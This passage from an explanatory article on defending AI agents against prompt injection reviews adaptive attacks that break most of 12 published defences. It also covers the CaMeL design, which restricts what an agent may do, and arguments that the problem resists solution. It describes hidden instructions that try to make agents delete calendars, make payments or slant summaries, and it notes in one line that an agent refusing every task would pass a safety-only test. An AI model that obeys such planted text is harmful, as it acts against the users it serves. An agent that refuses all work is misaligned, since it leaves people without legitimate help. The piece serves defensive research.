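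If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed over 99% of the time. The lower measured figure suggests that the model resisted some attacks consistently and was weak against others. An attacker who finds one of these weaknesses can exploit it repeatedly, as spammers did with their lists of good words.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

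Designers of defences often test them on a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argued that this repeats the mistake behind the long series of broken image defences. They examined 12 published defences for language models, some against prompt injection and some against other attacks. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Once the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, most of the 12 failed in over 90% of trials.

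Two of the defences are designed to keep the model's attention on the user's request. As few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded against them, but when attacks were adapted to these defences, more than 95% succeeded against each.

A fixed test collection contains attacks that worked on earlier systems. A good score therefore shows only that a defence stops attackers who do not react to it, as in Dalvi and colleagues' spam tests. Nasr and colleagues consider current testing practice worse than it was for image classifiers a decade ago, when researchers at least had reliable automatic attacks.

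They also gave their attackers a large amount of computing power, and did not count a defence as secure if a day's work on a cluster of chips could defeat it. This is stricter than the standard in the Gmail study, where the classifier only had to stop being the weakest part. The right standard depends on the attacker. A defence that recognises familiar wording could stop much of the hidden instruction text now on the web, because so much of it comes from a few templates, but it would do little against an attacker willing to spend a day on one valuable target.

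### Limiting what the agent may do

A different approach assumes that hidden instructions will sometimes fool the model and restricts what can happen next. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the file he requested in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request in three steps:

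1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: open the notes, find the file's name and Bob's address, fetch the file, send it.
2. A second model reads the notes and fills in the name and the address. It cannot use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks every action against a security policy before allowing it.

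If the notes contain a hidden order to delete the user's calendar, nothing happens, because the program has no step that deletes anything. A hidden order could still make the second model return a false address. The policy has to prevent the file from going there, for instance by allowing it to go only to people who already have access to it and requiring the user's approval for anyone else.

The guarantee therefore comes from the software around the models, and it holds however cleverly the attacker words the text. It is only as good as the policies, and a user who approves every request without reading it loses part of the protection. On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this guarantee, while an undefended system completed 84%. CaMeL also had to process nearly three times as much text. It does not suit some tasks, such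 as "do whatever this email asks", because the first model cannot write the program without reading the email.

CaMeL also does not protect the content of an answer, so hidden text can still distort a summary the user asks for. Of the 2026 cases, CaMeL would probably have stopped the $3 payment, since a request for programming help does not normally include a purchase. It would not have stopped an assistant from calling a phishing email urgent, or a court's software from producing a one-sided summary of a motion.

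To close part of this gap, Barracuda recommends removing hidden elements and invisible characters before a model reads the material, and requiring a person to approve payments and changes to suppliers' details. Removing hidden text would have blocked the instructions in the court filing and the $3 page's instructions to agents. An attacker could respond by putting the instruction in plain view on a page that people seldom read closely. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

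### Harder than the pixel problem?

Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than small changes to images, and that another decade of work may bring little real progress.

Prompt injection is hard to define mainly because the attack has no set limit. It can be any text in anything the model reads, spread over several steps if necessary. Rando and colleagues accept that the attacker's goal is often clear, as when an agent sends an email it should not have sent. The goal is less clear when the only result is a slanted answer. A web page's praise for a product should influence a summary of the page, while a hidden order to praise the product should not. A visible sentence urging AI systems to recommend the product falls somewhere in between.

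The problem is harder to solve partly because researchers lack a good automatic attack. Words, like bytes, are discrete, so a program cannot change them in small steps along a gradient, and people still find better attacks than programs do. Adversarial training needs strong attacks, and without them developers train mostly on attacks they already know about.

Testing an agent's defenses is harder than testing an image classifier's robustness, which takes only a test set and a count of errors. A fair test of an agent needs realistic email accounts, payment systems and other tools, which are expensive to build, so researchers simulate them. They often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and that model can make mistakes or be attacked itself. They also have to check that the defended agent is still useful, because an agent that refuses every task would also pass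 a test of safety alone. Companies change their models without notice, so researchers can't repeat an earlier test on the same system.

Rando and colleagues discuss several opposing views, including the view that the field is finally working on the right problem. Researchers could have invented an artificial limit for text, such as a fixed number of added words, but chose to study attackers without such a limit. Gilmer and colleagues asked for something close to this in 2018.

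Others think layers of filters and monitoring may make successful attacks rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems protect users, but worry that their complexity and secrecy prevent outsiders from testing them properly. They also argue that if newer models are harder to attack, this may be progress in the average case but not in the worst case. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 fit this argument, since it had the lowest attack success rate of the models compared, but an attacker given a hundred attempts still usually succeeded.

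Their pessimism about principled defences applies less well to CaMeL, although Carlini and Tramèr worked on both papers. The defences that Rando and colleagues list try to make the model behave well or to detect bad inputs and outputs, and nobody has formally defined "well" or "bad" here. CaMeL's designers asked a narrower question, whether a stranger's text can cause an action that the user's request and the security policy do not allow. That question has a definite answer even when the stranger can write anything. Rando and colleagues recommend working on well-defined parts of the larger problem, where researchers can measure progress.
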